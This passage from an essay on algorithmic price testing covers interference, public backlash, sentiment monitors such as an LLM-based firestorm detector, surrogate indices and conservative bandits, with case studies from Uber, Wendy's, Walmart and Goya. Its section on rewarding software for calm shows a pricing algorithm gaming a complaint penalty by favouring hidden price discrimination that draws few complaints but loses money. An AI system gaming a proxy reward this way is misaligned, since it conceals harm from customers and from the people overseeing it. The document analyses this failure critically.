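Suppose the grocery app tries a pricing rule on 5% of its customers, and the rule adds $0.20 to the margin on each order. A newspaper finds out, and customers order 3% less, whether or not the rule was applied to them.

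| | Old prices | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 190,000 | 10,000 |
| Weekly orders before the scandal | 190,000 | 10,000 |
| Weekly orders after the scandal | 184,300 | 9,700 |
| Weekly margin per customer after the scandal | $4.85 | $5.04 |

Orders fall by the same percentage in each group, so the rule's measured effect on orders is zero. The rule still appears to raise the margin per customer by 4%, as it did before the scandal. But the app is losing about $28,000 a week compared with never having tried the rule. If the company running the app relies on the test, it will extend the rule to everyone.

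Statisticians call this interference, because one group's treatment affects the other group's results. The firm wants to know the global treatment effect, which is the result if everybody gets the rule minus the result if nobody does. What it measures is

direct effect + (public effect on the test group − public effect on the control group),

and when a scandal hits both groups equally, the bracket is zero. A larger test would not help, since more customers reduce random error but not this bias. Nor would the usual significance test give a warning. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) points out that interference generally distorts the estimate of random error as well as the estimate of the effect.

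Most research on interference in price tests concerns sales that move from one product to another. In *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023), a platform raises the price of some of its products and leaves the rest unchanged. Some customers who would have paid the higher price if it applied everywhere buy a cheaper product instead, so the estimated effect on profit can have the wrong sign. This exaggerates the sales a firm would lose by raising all its prices. Outrage makes the test understate the loss, because it lowers sales in the control group too.

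A small test also offers less protection if customers outside it hear about a bad price and react. A newspaper can report an unfair price that 5% of customers saw as easily as one that everyone saw, so the app risks a scandal affecting its whole business to earn extra margin on one order in 20.

### Comparing regions, launch dates and periods

The app could instead apply the rule to everyone in some regions and nobody in others. This works if the anger stays local. If the news spreads and orders fall by 3% in the regions with the rule and 2% elsewhere, the comparison shows a loss of 1%. Regions are also few and differ for many reasons. Suppose there are 20 of them, half with the rule, and each region's orders ordinarily vary by about 3% over the period. The 95% margin of error on the difference is then

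1.96 · 3% · √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 2.6%.

The app could only just detect a 3% loss confined to the regions with the rule, but not the 1% difference between regions that remains once the anger spreads.

Another option is to launch the rule on a different date in each region. If orders fall about a month after the launch in one region after another, the rule is very likely the cause, because few other explanations would follow the same timetable. This is a good way to detect churn, but a national scandal lowers orders everywhere in the same week, including in regions that have had the rule for a year and regions that don't have it yet. The launch dates then don't help identify the cause, and software that looks for the most recent change will attribute the drop to whatever the firm launched last.

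Firms can also run a switchback experiment, which alternates the price for everyone over time. There is no simultaneous control group for public outrage to contaminate, but anger carries over from one period to the next, as in the table of surcharge blocks above. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) also describes how customers who notice the alternation may wait for the next low price, which moves sales out of the expensive periods and makes demand look more sensitive to price than it is.

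After a single scandal, the firm may be able to make only a before-and-after comparison. Hendel and colleagues' estimate of the cottage cheese boycott's effect is about as good as this method gets, partly because the protesters had announced which product they were boycotting and what price they wanted. Without such an announcement, the comparison can show how much a firm lost but not why.

To try to close this gap, Hansen and colleagues showed 997 respondents the logos of brands hit by the German firestorms they studied, asked whether they remembered a firestorm, and had those who did choose its cause from a list of eight. If people remember the right cause a year or more later, it is more plausible that the firestorm changed their opinion of the brand. But people who remember a firestorm may not buy less because of it. The respondents also may not resemble the brands' customers, since they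 were 25 years old on average and two-thirds were women.

### When Uber turned surge pricing off

On January 28, 2017, New York taxi drivers stopped serving JFK airport for an hour to protest President Donald Trump's order barring immigration from seven Muslim-majority countries. Uber kept operating and announced on Twitter that it had turned off surge pricing (raising fares when demand is high) at the airport. A spokesman told Fortune (2017) that the company wanted to avoid profiting from the protest. Many people took the announcement as an attempt to break the strike, and the hashtag #DeleteUber spread. *200,000 Users Have Left Uber in the #DeleteUber Protest* (Shen, 2017) cites a New York Times report that more than 200,000 customers deleted their accounts within a week. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Uber (2019) wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of customers stopped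 using the service within days.

Software that compared fares at JFK with account deletions would detect an unusually low fare just before many users deleted their accounts. It would learn to leave surge pricing on the next time a crisis raised demand. But Uber had left surge pricing on during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and that angered people too.

Software that looked up which fares each departing customer had seen would reach a different wrong conclusion. Almost none of those 200,000 people can have been looking for a ride at JFK that evening, so their records would show ordinary fares in other places, and the software would attribute their departures to those fares.

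There is good evidence that politics, rather than a price, caused the outrage. According to Sustainalytics, a firm that assesses companies for investors, many users had already complained on social media about chief executive Travis Kalanick's place on a Trump advisory team. The announcement about fares gave people who were already angry an occasion to protest. Uber's response also addressed politics rather than fares. An article in the HKS Student Review, a Harvard student publication, reports that the company emailed departing users about its views on immigration, and that Kalanick gave up his advisory role.

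The size of the loss is harder to establish. The International Business Times reported data from the analytics company 1010data showing that Uber's weekly user growth dipped in the 30 days after January 29, while growth at its rival Lyft jumped. Lyft is a flawed control group, even though the two had otherwise moved closely together, because customers were switching between them. If 100 people leave Uber for Lyft, the difference between the companies changes by 200, twice what Uber lost. Uber's share of the two companies' combined market had also been falling for three years, from more than 90% to about three-quarters, so part of any later decline would have happened anyway.

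The long-term cost of #DeleteUber is impossible to separate from the effects of the events that followed. Uber's prospectus lists an employee's blog post alleging sexual harassment, investigations into a tool allegedly designed to evade the authorities, a lawsuit by the self-driving car company Waymo, and a data breach. Uber says that adverse publicity in 2017 significantly affected its position in the United States and Canada, but gives no separate figure for the campaign.

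### Wendy's and a price that never changed

In February 2024, Kirk Tanner, chief executive of the hamburger chain Wendy's, told analysts that the company would begin testing "dynamic pricing" as early as 2025. PYMNTS's *Wendy's Insists It Has No Plans to Test Surge Pricing* quotes the remark from a transcript of the call. Headlines compared the plan to Uber's surge pricing, and The Conversation reports that #BoycottWendys trended on social media. YouGov's measure of whether people were hearing good or bad things about the brand turned negative.

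Wendy's said in a statement that the media had misconstrued its plans. It said it would not raise prices at busy times, and that its new digital menu boards might let it offer discounts at slow times. A customer who eats at noon can pay the same price under a lunchtime surcharge as under an afternoon discount, but people in the Canadian surveys objected much less to losing a discount.

The backlash against Wendy's was caused by a sentence in a call with analysts, which pricing systems don't record, and not by a price change. If sales had fallen, a pricing algorithm would have estimated weaker demand at the existing prices and might have cut them. If it had been testing a new price for french fries that week, it might have attributed the drop to that price.

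Before-and-after comparisons are also unreliable in this case, because other companies and Wendy's itself reacted within days. Burger King advertised a "No urge to surge" promotion, and Wendy's announced a month of $1 burgers. The change in sales would therefore have been

backlash + Burger King's promotion + $1 burgers + ordinary variation,

with only the total visible. A fall of 1%, for instance, could mean that the backlash cost 4% of sales and the cheap burgers brought back 3%, or that the backlash cost 1% and the burgers did nothing. Software that evaluated the $1 offer against the weeks before it would also underestimate how well such offers work, since it would charge the backlash to the burgers.

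### False rumors about Walmart's price labels

Wendy's had mentioned dynamic pricing, but in 2026 Walmart faced anger over something it wasn't doing. It was replacing paper price tags with digital labels, the subject of the false scanning rumors mentioned earlier, and 2,300 of its US stores had them by March. Modern Retail's *'It's not our approach'* (2026) reported in June that a Walmart executive had denied the labels were for surge pricing. In September the chief executive, John Furner, published a letter saying that Walmart doesn't and won't set prices by who the customer is or the time of day.

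Digital labels let stores change prices within seconds, but stores don't necessarily use them this way. Durbin and D'Innocenzio mention researchers who tracked prices at an unnamed grocery chain and found "virtually no surge pricing" after it introduced the labels.

There appears to be no published estimate of any sales Walmart lost to the rumors. If the rumors did drive shoppers away, a learning algorithm would misinterpret the drop in sales. Walmart is installing the labels in stages, which resembles a staggered launch. Stores with labels can update prices more easily, so they may also change them more often. If shoppers avoided only those stores, the software could attribute the lost sales to frequent price changes. It would then make fewer changes, including price cuts, and the rumors would continue. If shoppers avoided all Walmart stores equally, comparing stores with and without labels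 would not reveal the loss.

Furner's letter may have a drawback that doesn't appear in sales data. *Walmart says it's not using personal information to set prices* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) quotes him as promising that a sudden rush for an item is "never a reason to charge you more". Furner says the practice would violate the company's low-price business model in any case, so Walmart may have given up very little. But it can't now test such a price to find out without breaking a public promise.

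## Sentiment monitors and other early signals

Walmart could answer the rumors about its shelf labels because people were spreading them in public. A sentiment monitor could give pricing software the same kind of information. It scans public messages or complaints and scores how angry customers are, and a firm could use that score in place of the backlash cost that its software never records.

In theory, the sentiment score removes three of the four obstacles to learning, but not the fourth, because it does not reveal which price made people angry. It arrives within minutes instead of months. It is also available every day, whereas the grocery app's first scandal occurs after nearly three years on average. Finally, it can run from 0 for calm to 1 for fury, and the optimistic pricing rule needs rewards within a known range.

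The firm can use the score as an alarm, which halts a price test when anger passes some threshold. Or it can build the score into what the software tries to maximize:

reward = money from the sale − λ · S,

where S is the anger score and λ is the number of dollars deducted per point of anger. Either use works only if the monitor recognizes anger and if anger goes together with losses.

### From counting messages to reading conversations

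*Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms* (Shala, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from 2015 that used statistical methods from disease surveillance. Health agencies compare the number of reported cases with the number they normally expect, and raise an alarm when the excess is too large to be chance. The detector did the same with the number of messages about a company over short intervals.

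Suppose a brand gets an average of 20 angry messages an hour, each sent independently of the others. The hourly count then has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, and an alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 34 messages. Chance alone would set it off about once every 370 hours, or about 24 times a year. Real messages come in bursts, because people reply to one another, so there would be more false alarms than this.

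Strathern, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Against the Others! Detecting Moral Outrage in Social Media Networks*, looked at wording as well as volume. They studied 21 firestorms in a 10% sample of all tweets, following the same users through the week before each outbreak and the week after it began. They expected people who join an outrage to talk less about themselves and more about a common target, which would change the pronouns they use. One of the best cues was a simpler one, a jump in mentions of the most-mentioned account at the start of a firestorm. But Strathern and colleagues point out that an account can also attract that much attention for a positive reason, and their word counts missed many cynical remarks.

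Sarcasm is a serious problem for software that monitors customer sentiment about prices. A shopper who writes "Great, another dollar for the same eggs" is complaining without using any angry words. Shala and colleagues cite case studies in which automated sentiment analysis was right only 74% of the time, and did much worse on seemingly positive messages in very sarcastic discussions. A language model can use the rest of the conversation to work out what the shopper meant.

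### A test on 200 Reddit threads

Shala and colleagues collected 200 discussion threads from the website Reddit, half of them firestorms and half ordinary conversations. Their detector uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. After every five comments, up to a limit of 100, the model reads the thread so far and estimates three indicators:

- the share of comments that are negative
- the escalation level, from 0 to 1, which reflects how far people are piling on and intensifying the attack
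- the number of different people who are adding to the conflict.

The system issues a warning when all three reach their thresholds and the model also judges that a firestorm is emerging or under way.

To set the thresholds, the researchers tried 125 combinations on 80 of the threads and kept the one with the highest value of

2 · (share of firestorms caught) − (share of ordinary threads flagged) − (small penalty for slow detection).

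By this formula, catching one more firestorm in a hundred is worth flagging two more ordinary threads in a hundred. The best-scoring combination was a negative share of 0.4, an escalation level of 0.2 and three contributors. The last two were the lowest values tested, so more sensitive settings might have scored better.

On the other 120 threads, the detector caught 59 of 60 firestorms, after an average of 8.56 comments in threads that typically grew to well over a hundred. Since the first check comes at the fifth comment, most warnings came at the first or second check. The detector also falsely flagged 13 of the 60 ordinary threads, or 22%. With so few threads, the true rate could be between about 13% and 34%.

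The choice of threads probably made the task too easy. Of the 100 ordinary threads, 85 came from science forums such as r/askscience, and none came from consumer forums, which supplied 15 of the firestorms. The detector may therefore have learned little more than to distinguish angry arguments from polite scientific answers, while a firm needs it to distinguish angry consumer threads from normal ones. On a forum where people go to complain about shops, even a quiet day may include threads with 40% negative comments and three annoyed customers, so the false alarm rate there is probably above 22%.

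The labels are also open to question. One person decided which threads were firestorms, using the same definition that guided the model's instructions, so some of the agreement between the person and the model comes from that shared definition.

### When almost every alarm is false

Half of the threads in the test were firestorms, which is nothing like the real proportion. If b is the share of threads that are firestorms, c the share of firestorms caught, and f the share of ordinary threads flagged, then

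P(firestorm | alarm) = c·b / [c·b + f·(1 − b)].

Suppose 1 thread in 1,000 is a firestorm. In 100,000 threads, the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 firestorms. It would also flag about 21,600 of the 99,900 ordinary threads, so only about 1 alarm in 221 would be real.

| Share of threads that are firestorms | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the test) | 82% | 0.2 |
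| 1 in 10 | 34% | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.4% | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.45% | 220 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.09% | 1,100 |

For a single brand, the share of threads that belong to a firestorm may be even lower than 1 in 1,000. Hansen and colleagues' German count works out to one firestorm per brand every 27 years. A brand with ten new threads a day would have nearly 100,000 threads in that time. If 20 of them were about its one firestorm, the share would be about 1 in 5,000.

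Whether this matters depends on what the firm does with an alarm. With ten threads a day, the firm would get about two false alarms daily, and an employee could read those threads quickly. But if every alarm automatically halted the price test, the test would have only a 9% chance of getting through its first day and almost no chance of lasting two weeks.

A shorter interruption is also hard to justify. Suppose the grocery app pauses its new pricing rule for a week after each alarm, giving up $40,000 of extra margin each time. If 1 alarm in 221 is real and the pause prevents the whole $9 million scandal, it saves about $41,000 per alarm on average, barely more than it costs. In practice the pause would prevent much less, because customers only get angry online after they have found out about a practice. By the time Instacart ended its price tests, for example, politicians and regulators had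 already stepped in. If pausing avoids a tenth of the damage, it saves about $4,100 per alarm.

The firm could check each alarm with a more careful second reading. Shala and colleagues also had the model judge complete threads, and it caught 88 of 100 firestorms and flagged 5 of 100 ordinary threads. If the two modes' errors were independent, using one after the other would raise the share of alarms that are real from 1 in 221 to about 1 in 14. That estimate is optimistic because the same model reads the same comments both times. The second reading also has to wait until the thread is finished.

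A newer, stronger model might do far better, but proving it would take a much larger test. When 1 thread in 1,000 is a firestorm, half of all alarms will be real only if the detector flags no more than about 1 in 1,000 ordinary threads. To show a false-alarm rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test the detector on about 3,000 ordinary threads from the forums the firm wants to monitor, without one false alarm.

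### Angry posts and rising sales

Even if the monitor detects anger perfectly, the firm still has to know whether angry posts mean lost sales. The best-known study of this found that sales went up.

In July 2020, Robert Unanue, the chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Many Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more Goya products. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023), only 18 of the more than 1,500 media stories with Goya in the headline mentioned the buycott. Boycott calls also dominated on Twitter.

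*Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) compared this with the purchase records of 33,486 households. Goya's sales rose by 22%, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. In heavily Republican counties, sales rose by 56.4%. There was no strong boycott in heavily Democratic counties or among Latinos, the brand's core customers. Kellogg Insight attributes the imbalance to the fact that only 7% of American households bought Goya regularly and could boycott it, whereas any household could start buying it. Software that penalizes negative sentiment would have applied a heavy penalty during some of Goya's best weeks for sales.

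Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in a *Comment* on the study, doubt that other brands can expect the same. Unanue had announced a large food donation at the same event, which may have won customers over. Trump and his daughter Ivanka then posed with Goya products, which could have worked like a celebrity advertisement even without calls for a buycott. And because Goya is family-owned, people may have thought a boycott was unlikely to remove its chief executive.

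Bronnenberg and Dubé also question whether sales are the right measure, since a boycott may be meant to attract bad publicity. One estimate they cite puts the negative coverage of Goya at $47 million. Less than six months later, Goya's board voted to censure its chief executive, Unanue. Harm to a chief executive matters less to shareholders than lost sales, but a firm may still count it as a backlash cost, and sales records would not include it.

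In a *Rejoinder* (2022), Liaukonyte and colleagues added a second case. In January 2022, people angry about Joe Rogan's podcast called for a boycott of the music service Spotify, whose share price fell by 12% at about the same time. Card payments from a panel of 1.56 million Americans showed no detectable change in Spotify's paying subscribers or revenue over the next eight weeks. The researchers concluded that Twitter chatter is "not a great proxy" for the effect on sales. Their data did not show how much people listened, so they would have missed a drop in listening among users of the free service. Spotify is also harder to leave than most shops, because users build up playlists over years.

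By contrast, sales of the American beer Bud Light were 28% lower in the three months after the brand worked with a transgender influencer in April 2023, as Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024) report in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*. They were still well down at the end of the year, partly because shops had given the beer less shelf space. In the first month, Liaukonyte warned in MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) that the Goya boycott had worked best on products that are easy to replace, such as beans, and worse on its adobo seasoning, and that another light beer is very easy to find. A monitor that scores only the tone and number of messages doesn't account for substitutes, which may determine whether anger costs a company anything.

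All three disputes were about politics, which limits what a firm can infer from them about prices. When some customers are angry at a firm over politics, people on the other side may buy more from it, but shoppers probably wouldn't buy more to support a rush surcharge. The Israeli cottage cheese boycott, which was about a price, cut sales to about 30% below the predicted level. Anger over a price may therefore be a better sign of lost sales than anger over a politician. But nobody appears to have measured how many dollars a firm loses for a given amount of anger over a price, and a firm needs that figure to set λ.

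### Customers who leave without complaining

A monitor can also miss losses when customers leave without complaining. Survey estimates of how often customers have problems vary widely, but many customers stay silent in public. Customer Care Measurement & Consulting's *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (2025) reports that 77% of American customers had a problem with a product or service in the past year, and that 64% of those felt rage. In the same survey, one in four posted publicly about their most serious problem, according to Chain Drug Review's *Customers are angrier than ever, new survey shows*. In the European Commission's *Consumer conditions survey* (2025), only roughly one in five EU consumers reported a problem, and about a quarter of those did nothing about it.

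Customers who don't complain may still buy less. A vendor's press release, *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks*, reports that after a bad experience, 29% of customers tell the company and 30% tell nobody, while 47% of bad experiences lead people to spend less. These figures are self-reported and published by a company with something to sell, so records of actual behavior deserve more weight.

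*The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) uses such records from the online marketplace eBay. Of more than 44 million sales in October 2011, buyers left negative feedback on 0.39%. They opened a formal dispute over more than 1%, although that takes much more effort. So in at least 268,000 sales, a buyer was unhappy enough to start a dispute but left no negative feedback. Buyers may have kept quiet because sellers can see who left feedback, and some sellers harassed those who complained.

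The ratings that eBay displayed were therefore almost useless for comparing sellers. The average seller had 99.3% positive feedback, counting only the sales that received any. Nosko and Tadelis also counted the sales without feedback. If two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, the first from 120 sales and the second from 150, both display 99%. But as a share of all sales, the first has 82.5% positive ratings and the second 66%, because more of the second seller's buyers left no feedback. Buyers who dealt with sellers like the second were less likely to return to eBay.

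*Some Customers Would Rather Leave Without Saying Goodbye* (Ascarza, Netzer and Hardie, 2018) distinguishes silent departures from open ones at a website that emails its customers daily deals. Over about ten weeks, 8.8% of 1,000 customers unsubscribed. The researchers estimated that even more had left silently, staying on the mailing list but ignoring nearly every email. These customers opened about 5% of the emails, and each had a 95% chance of still being in the silent group when the next email came. The site seldom won anyone back, so a firm that waits for complaints may find out too late. The study measured ignored emails, not reactions to prices, and some of the silent customers may never have been interested in the deals.

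Complaints are also misleading if unhappy customers complain most where they are least able to leave. *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021) analyzes 4 million tweets to or about US airlines. When an airline's flights ran late in a city, people there tweeted more about the airline, and the increase was larger where it operated a large share of the flights. In the paper's model, customers complain because they expect to keep dealing with the firm and hope for compensation, while a passenger with a choice of airlines can book another one next time. If shoppers behave the same way, a pricing algorithm that compares complaints between towns will find the most complaints where customers are stuck with the firm and far fewer where they are leaving.

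### Combining several early signals

Besides tracking complaints, a firm can check whether customers skip a week, buy less or stop opening the app. In 2019, the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index, which combines several such signals into a forecast of a long-run result.

The firm first looks at customers from the past, whose later purchases it already knows. For each pattern of early behavior s, it estimates

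h(s) = average long-run profit from past customers who behaved like s.

It then runs its price test for a few weeks, works out h for every customer in the test, and compares the averages:

estimated long-run effect = average h under the new price − average h under the old price.

Suppose the grocery app's records show that customers who ordered in all four weeks of a month brought in $100 over the next six months. Those who skipped a week brought in $70, and those who stopped ordering brought in $10.

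| Behavior in the first four weeks | Later profit per customer | Share under old prices | Share with surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered every week | $100 | 80% | 78% |
| Skipped a week | $70 | 15% | 16% |
| Stopped ordering | $10 | 5% | 6% |
| **Average h** | | **$91.00** | **$89.80** |

The index predicts that the surcharge will lose $1.20 per customer, months before the app could observe the whole loss. If complaints help predict who leaves, the firm can include them in s and estimate their weight from past data instead of guessing a value for λ.

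The calculation assumes surrogacy, which means that the price affects a customer's long-run value only through the early signals in the index. Customers with the same early behavior must then be worth the same later, whichever price they saw. Suppose a customer resents the surcharge but orders every week as usual until she finds another shop in month three. The index assigns her the same $100 value as a contented customer. If offended customers behaved like her, the index at four weeks would detect little more than the few who had already left.

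The relation between early behavior and later profit must also be the same in the test as in the past. In Xu's vending machine experiment, a price increase initially kept many people away, but the number of visitors then recovered. If most customers who disappeared in earlier years had moved or changed jobs, an index built on their records would count the people put off by the new price as lost for good and exaggerate the harm.

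Adding signals helps if they measure different things. Ascarza and colleagues found that customers at risk of unsubscribing opened 56% of their emails, while engaged customers opened 52%. A firm that tracked only opens would have concluded that the at-risk customers were slightly more loyal. But engaged customers clicked on a deal in about 23% of emails, and those at risk did so in about 5%.

Nosko and Tadelis tested an early signal in a randomized experiment on eBay, where search results favored sellers with more positive ratings per sale, counting sales that received no rating. Buyers who saw those results were significantly more likely to come back and buy again. This is encouraging because acting on the measure changed how many buyers returned, rather than just identifying those who were already loyal. The measure concerned seller quality, though, so a firm would have to repeat the experiment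 with prices.

A firm can check its index against old price tests for which it has both the early signals and the final results. This is a good check for ordinary churn if some of those tests included prices that offended people. It is not much use for scandals, because a firm with one scandal or none in its records can't estimate how early behavior relates to the cost of the next one. And a practice that remains secret may produce no early signal.

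### What happens when software is rewarded for calm

The score is an imperfect measurement even before the firm adds it to the reward. Once the firm does so, the software also starts choosing prices that lower the score, including some that leave customers no better off.

Suppose the grocery app compares two rules that each add $0.20 to the margin on an order. One is a surcharge that customers can see, and the other secretly charges some customers more for the same goods. The surcharge draws 4 complaints per 1,000 orders and has a true backlash cost of $0.15 per order. The hidden rule draws only 1 complaint per 5,000 orders, but the risk of a scandal raises its true backlash cost to $0.30 per order. The app sets its penalty at $37.50 per complaint, which works out to the correct $0.15 per order for the surcharge.

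| | Open surcharge | Hidden price differences |
|---|---|---|
| Extra margin per order | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |
| Penalty for complaints | −$0.15 | −$0.01 |
| Reward the software records | +$0.05 | +$0.19 |
| True value per order | +$0.05 | −$0.10 |

Although nobody programmed the software to be secretive, it picks the hidden rule, which loses money, because the penalty leaves that rule with the higher recorded reward. Without the penalty, the two rules would have had the same recorded reward.

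A larger penalty makes the gap wider. The software prefers the hidden rule to the surcharge whenever

λ · (complaints under surcharge − complaints under hidden rule) > margin from surcharge − margin from hidden rule.

The right-hand side is zero here, so any positive λ is enough. The software drops the hidden rule only when the penalty exceeds $1,000 per complaint. At that level, it would count $4 per order in complaints against the open surcharge and reject nearly every price that might draw a complaint.

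Such a penalty would favor practices like Instacart's price tests, which no shopper could detect alone. A monitor of public anger would probably have rated the tests safe for most of the time before outsiders exposed them.

The score can also improve because customers have left. If a new rule makes 1,000 people complain every week, and 400 of them then go to another shop, complaints fall by 40%. Software that uses only the score would respond as if customers were getting used to the rule. Software that sets individual prices could also learn which people seldom complain and charge them more.

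### An alarm is safer than a penalty

A sentiment score is easier to use as an alarm than as a penalty. To set an alarm, the firm only has to decide how much anger justifies having someone look into it, and that person can dismiss a sarcastic joke or a political quarrel. A penalty requires the firm to put a dollar value on each point of anger, which is the number it lacked when it turned to the monitor. Goya's sales show that for some kinds of anger, even the sign of that value could be wrong.

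Errors also do less damage in an alarm that a person reviews than in a penalty. With ten threads a day, the Reddit detector's false alarms would take up some of the firm's reading time. In a penalty, each false alarm lowers the recorded reward of whatever price is in force. If false alarms affect all prices equally, they add noise and slow down learning. If they affect some prices more often, perhaps because the people who pay them are active on Reddit, the software will learn to avoid those prices for no good reason.

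An alarm does not entirely remove the bias towards hidden violations, because it ends the tests that cause an outcry and lets the quiet ones continue. Suppose a firm tries 100 openly offensive pricing rules and 100 hidden ones, and its alarm stops 90 of the open ones and 5 of the hidden ones. Of the 105 offensive rules still running, 95 are hidden. If the software keeps building new rules from the survivors, it will produce more hidden violations over time, even though the anger score was never part of its reward.

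## Conservative exploration and its limits

Conservative exploration limits in advance how much a price test may lose, whereas an alarm stops the test only after customers have become angry. The firm uses its current, accepted pricing policy as a baseline and lets the software try other prices only while total reward stays above a set share of what the baseline would have earned.

### A budget for experiments

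Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a manager who wants to try bandit algorithms on her company's website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. In the notation for prices, their constraint is

R(p₁) + R(p₂) + … + R(p_t) ≥ (1 − a) · t · R₀ for every t,

where R₀ is the average reward per customer at the baseline price and a is the allowance, the share of that reward the firm is willing to lose. Because the constraint applies after every customer, the firm can't lose heavily in the first month and make up for it by the end of the year. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the budget. Each customer who gets the baseline price adds a · R₀ to it.

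For each customer, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. It uses the optimistic rule to propose a price.
2. It calculates the lowest plausible budget if it charges that price. For this it values each price at its average reward minus the margin of uncertainty, or at zero if that is higher.
3. If this budget is zero or more, it charges the proposed price. Otherwise it charges the baseline price.

In the toy market, the baseline price of $3 earns $2 per customer. With an allowance of 5%, the software must average at least $1.90 per customer, so each customer charged the baseline price adds $0.10 to the budget. An untested price might earn nothing and use up $1.90, so the software must serve 19 customers at the baseline price before the first trial. Trials of a price then use less of the budget as data on it accumulate. Once the low estimate of a price's earnings per customer passes $1.90, charging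 that price adds to the budget.

If rewards are scaled so that one customer brings in at most 1, the regret is at most of the order of

√(K · T · L) + K · L / (a · R₀),

where K is the number of alternative prices, T is the number of customers and L is a factor that grows very slowly with T. The first term is ordinary regret, and the second is the cost of caution. With ten alternatives, a baseline that earns half the maximum and an allowance of 5%, caution costs about 400 customers' worth of the maximum reward, ignoring constants and L. An allowance of 1% raises this to 2,000. Wu and colleagues prove that, apart from L, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

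They also analyze a naive method, which charges the baseline price until the budget covers everything exploration might lose. With the same figures, building up that budget would take about 12,600 customers, so with only 10,000 the method would never try a new price.

In practice the algorithm is often more cautious than the constraint requires. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues simulated a version that could calculate its budget exactly in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), and its regret was almost the same as without any constraint. The extra regret therefore comes mainly from pessimistic estimates. Their algorithm adds up the rewards it has received and subtracts a single margin. If the proposed price is too risky, it looks for another promising price that is safe before falling back on the baseline. They also consider checking the constraint only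 every few days, which leaves more room to explore in between.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) adapts the constraint to software that learns from people's choices between two options. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, one of its algorithms never broke the constraint but had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained version. Always using the baseline led to 3.5 times the regret of the conservative algorithm.

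### Customers who differ and prices with lasting effects

Firms that personalize prices need a version that accounts for who the customer is. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) models the expected reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as the customer's location and the price offered. The software has to learn the weights. It keeps a set of all the weights that fit the data so far and calculates the budget under the least favorable ones. If that budget is negative, the software uses the baseline. Sales to one customer also help predict what others will do, and the extra regret from caution does not grow with the number of customers.

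However, the constraint applies only to the total, so a pricing rule that drives away a firm's best customers will satisfy it if sales to everyone else make up the difference.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because today's choice changes the situation the software faces tomorrow. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) points out that going back to the baseline may then fail to rebuild the budget. Suppose a scandal permanently reduces the grocery app's orders by 3%. At the old prices the app now earns $970,000 a week. With an allowance of 5% it still has to earn $950,000, so its budget grows by $20,000 a week instead of $50,000. If orders fall by more than 5%, the budget shrinks even at the old prices, and the fallback is no longer safe.

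The algorithm by Garcelon and colleagues may have to use the baseline for a number of rounds that grows like √T, whereas in the simpler problem that number hardly grows. In a simulated inventory problem, the algorithm never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained version often did early on. But the proof assumes the software can always return to any earlier situation, which is false when customers leave for good.

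### Average reward and the actual run

Wu and colleagues analyze the constraint using each price's true average reward, rather than what the firm actually earns from it. The distinction matters little when a firm sells thousands of cheap items, but a great deal when one bad week can cost $9 million.

The grocery app's norm-breaking rule earns $1.04 million a week before scandals, which cost $60,000 a week on average. Its true average is therefore $980,000, or 98% of the baseline. With a 5% allowance, the rule would satisfy the constraint even if the software had exact figures for how often scandals happen and what they cost. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) notes that constraints of this kind can permit losses that grow in proportion to time. For the app, a 5% allowance permits losses of $50,000 a week, or $2.6 million a year, indefinitely. The rule also satisfies the stricter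 constraint in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), which requires every choice to have an expected reward of at least 1 − a times the baseline's.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) presents an algorithm that is certain to satisfy its constraint on the reward a firm actually receives. Before each trial, the algorithm checks that the constraint would still hold if the trial earned nothing. This works because the model has no negative rewards, so zero is the worst possible result.

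A scandal can make a week's result far worse than zero. If the possible loss were $9 million, the same check would require a budget of $8.91 million before the app's first week under the rule. The old prices add $50,000 a week to that budget, so the app would have to wait 179 weeks, or almost three and a half years. If the worst scandal costs $81 million, the wait is 31 years. If the loss has no upper limit, the app can never try the rule. Avoiding this rule would be right, but the app would also have to reject every harmless price whose scandal risk it couldn't rule out.

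### How the norm-breaking rule passes every check

In the running example the software records only sales, so it doesn't even have the average cost of scandals. Under the rule it records $1.04 million a week and has to earn $950,000, so its budget grows by $90,000 a week. At the old prices the budget would grow by $50,000 a week. After a year it is about $4.7 million under the rule, compared with $2.6 million under the old prices, so breaking the norm gives the software more room to try other risky prices.

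A $9 million scandal wipes out the budget if it comes in any of the first 99 weeks. The chance of that is

1 − (149/150)^99 ≈ 48%.

So a constraint that the software records as satisfied every week has nearly an even chance of actually failing within two years. Even then, the software may not register the failure. If the cost consists of legal fees and lost business elsewhere in the company, the recorded budget keeps growing.

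### Charging for expected backlash

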